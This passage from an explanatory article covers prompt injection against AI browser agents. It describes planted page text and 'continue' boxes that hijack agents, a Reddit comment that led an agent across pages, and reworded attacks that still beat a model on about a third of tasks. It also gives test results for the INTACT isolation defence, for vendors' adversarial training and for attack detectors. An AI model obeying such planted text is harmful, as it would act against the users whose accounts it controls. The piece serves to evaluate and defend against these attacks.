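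Iqbal tested this on copies of 1,091 real web pages, using a model instructed to obey planted text. An ordinary planner that read the whole page followed the attack on 73.1% of them. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks added a step to the plan, and the worst result was a request for the user's consent. Most of these attacks used a planted text box with a "continue" button, which looks harmless to a model shown nothing else on the page. Consent requests would be fairly rare in normal use, because 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks involved no action on an outside company's element.

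The isolation raises the median planning time from 2.5 seconds to 83. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. The model also can't compare prices that appear in different elements, so it would struggle to find the cheapest flight. A language model examined the plans, which nobody carried out, and judged only the ordinary planner's choices suitable on 3.7% of tasks.

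INTACT would not fully defend against the Reddit attack. It treats everything a site's own server delivers as trustworthy, including comments from strangers. Iqbal also designed it for attacks on a single page, but the Reddit comment sent the agent through several pages.

### Training the model

All of these restrictions matter less if the model rarely obeys planted text. OpenAI has its automated attacker find texts that work, then trains the agent to ignore them, concentrating on the attacks that still succeed. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the model's standing instructions, and it plans to imitate any new techniques it sees criminals using. OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before and after its December 2025 update to Atlas.

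In Anthropic's August 2025 pilot, safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, eWeek reported. Anthropic later gave a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, in internal tests that combined techniques known to work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that on the evaluation first developed for the pilot, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the separate software that looks for attacks.

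This is clearly a large improvement, but the zero comes from a set of test attacks that Anthropic designed a year earlier for much weaker models. In the BrowseSafe++ experiments, which left out Anthropic's other protections, repeatedly rewording the attacks still defeated Sonnet 5 on almost a third of tasks.

### Looking for planted text

Another approach is to scan each page and withhold it from the agent if it seems to contain an attack. Perplexity's researchers built a detector called BrowseSafe to do this. When Wang and colleagues tested it on pages from their benchmark, it missed 41% to 64% of pages with planted text, depending on the type of site. It also raised false alarms on 7% to 39% of clean pages.

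Wang and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were promoting SOPGuard as a better alternative. They had also written their planted text to blend into each page, which makes it hard to detect. But they also reported that WebSentinel, a detector some of them had helped build, flagged up to 44% of clean pages, though it missed at most 1% of the attacks. None of the five detectors they tested had both few misses and few false alarms.

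False alarms are a serious problem because planted text is rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found it on about one page in 124,000. WARD, another of the detectors, caught nearly every attack but flagged at least 26% of clean pages. At that rate, it would raise about 32,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. The ratio might be better in an inbox that an attacker is targeting, but users would probably have turned the detector off by then.

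### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution to prompt injection. But it argues that a vendor can make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, because it can see inside its own models and has more computing power than most attackers. The company's long-term aim is an agent people can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Stuckey described the protections in Atlas as overlapping layers, backed by a team that responds quickly to new attacks.

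Willison was not persuaded, arguing that "99% is a failing grade" in application security because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He worried that adding layers could create a false sense of security, and thought it unfair to make users decide when signed-in browsing is safe. He also objected to comparing the agent to a colleague, because a colleague would face consequences for betraying someone's trust. But he praised the signed-out mode, and agreed that OpenAI could use what it sees across all its users to stop a new attack sooner.

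Others have reached similarly negative conclusions. Live Science reported scientists' warning that AI web browsers "aren't ready for the public," and Mascellino reported that researchers were still getting past the guardrails of several AI browsers in June 2026. Anthropic evidently thinks its own layers of defence are now good enough for general use. In August 2025 it said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release, and it made that release a year later.

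The disagreement is largely about what a low failure rate means. A rate of 0.08% might be tolerable for many tasks if failures happened at random. But attackers choose their wording and can keep trying, so a rate measured on known attacks may be a poor predictor of how well new attacks work. The tolerable rate also depends on the account, because a shop can refund an unwanted order, but a hijacked mailbox puts other accounts at risk.

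Stuckey compared hijacked agents to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, and hoped that people would learn to use agents responsibly. Willison replied that most users never learned to avoid viruses, and that viruses have been better contained on phones, where the system tightly restricts what software can do. The comparison with phones favours limiting the agent's access over relying on better judgement by the user or the model. In *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, OpenAI advised companies to take care with regulated, confidential or production data, and it let administrators turn the agent off.
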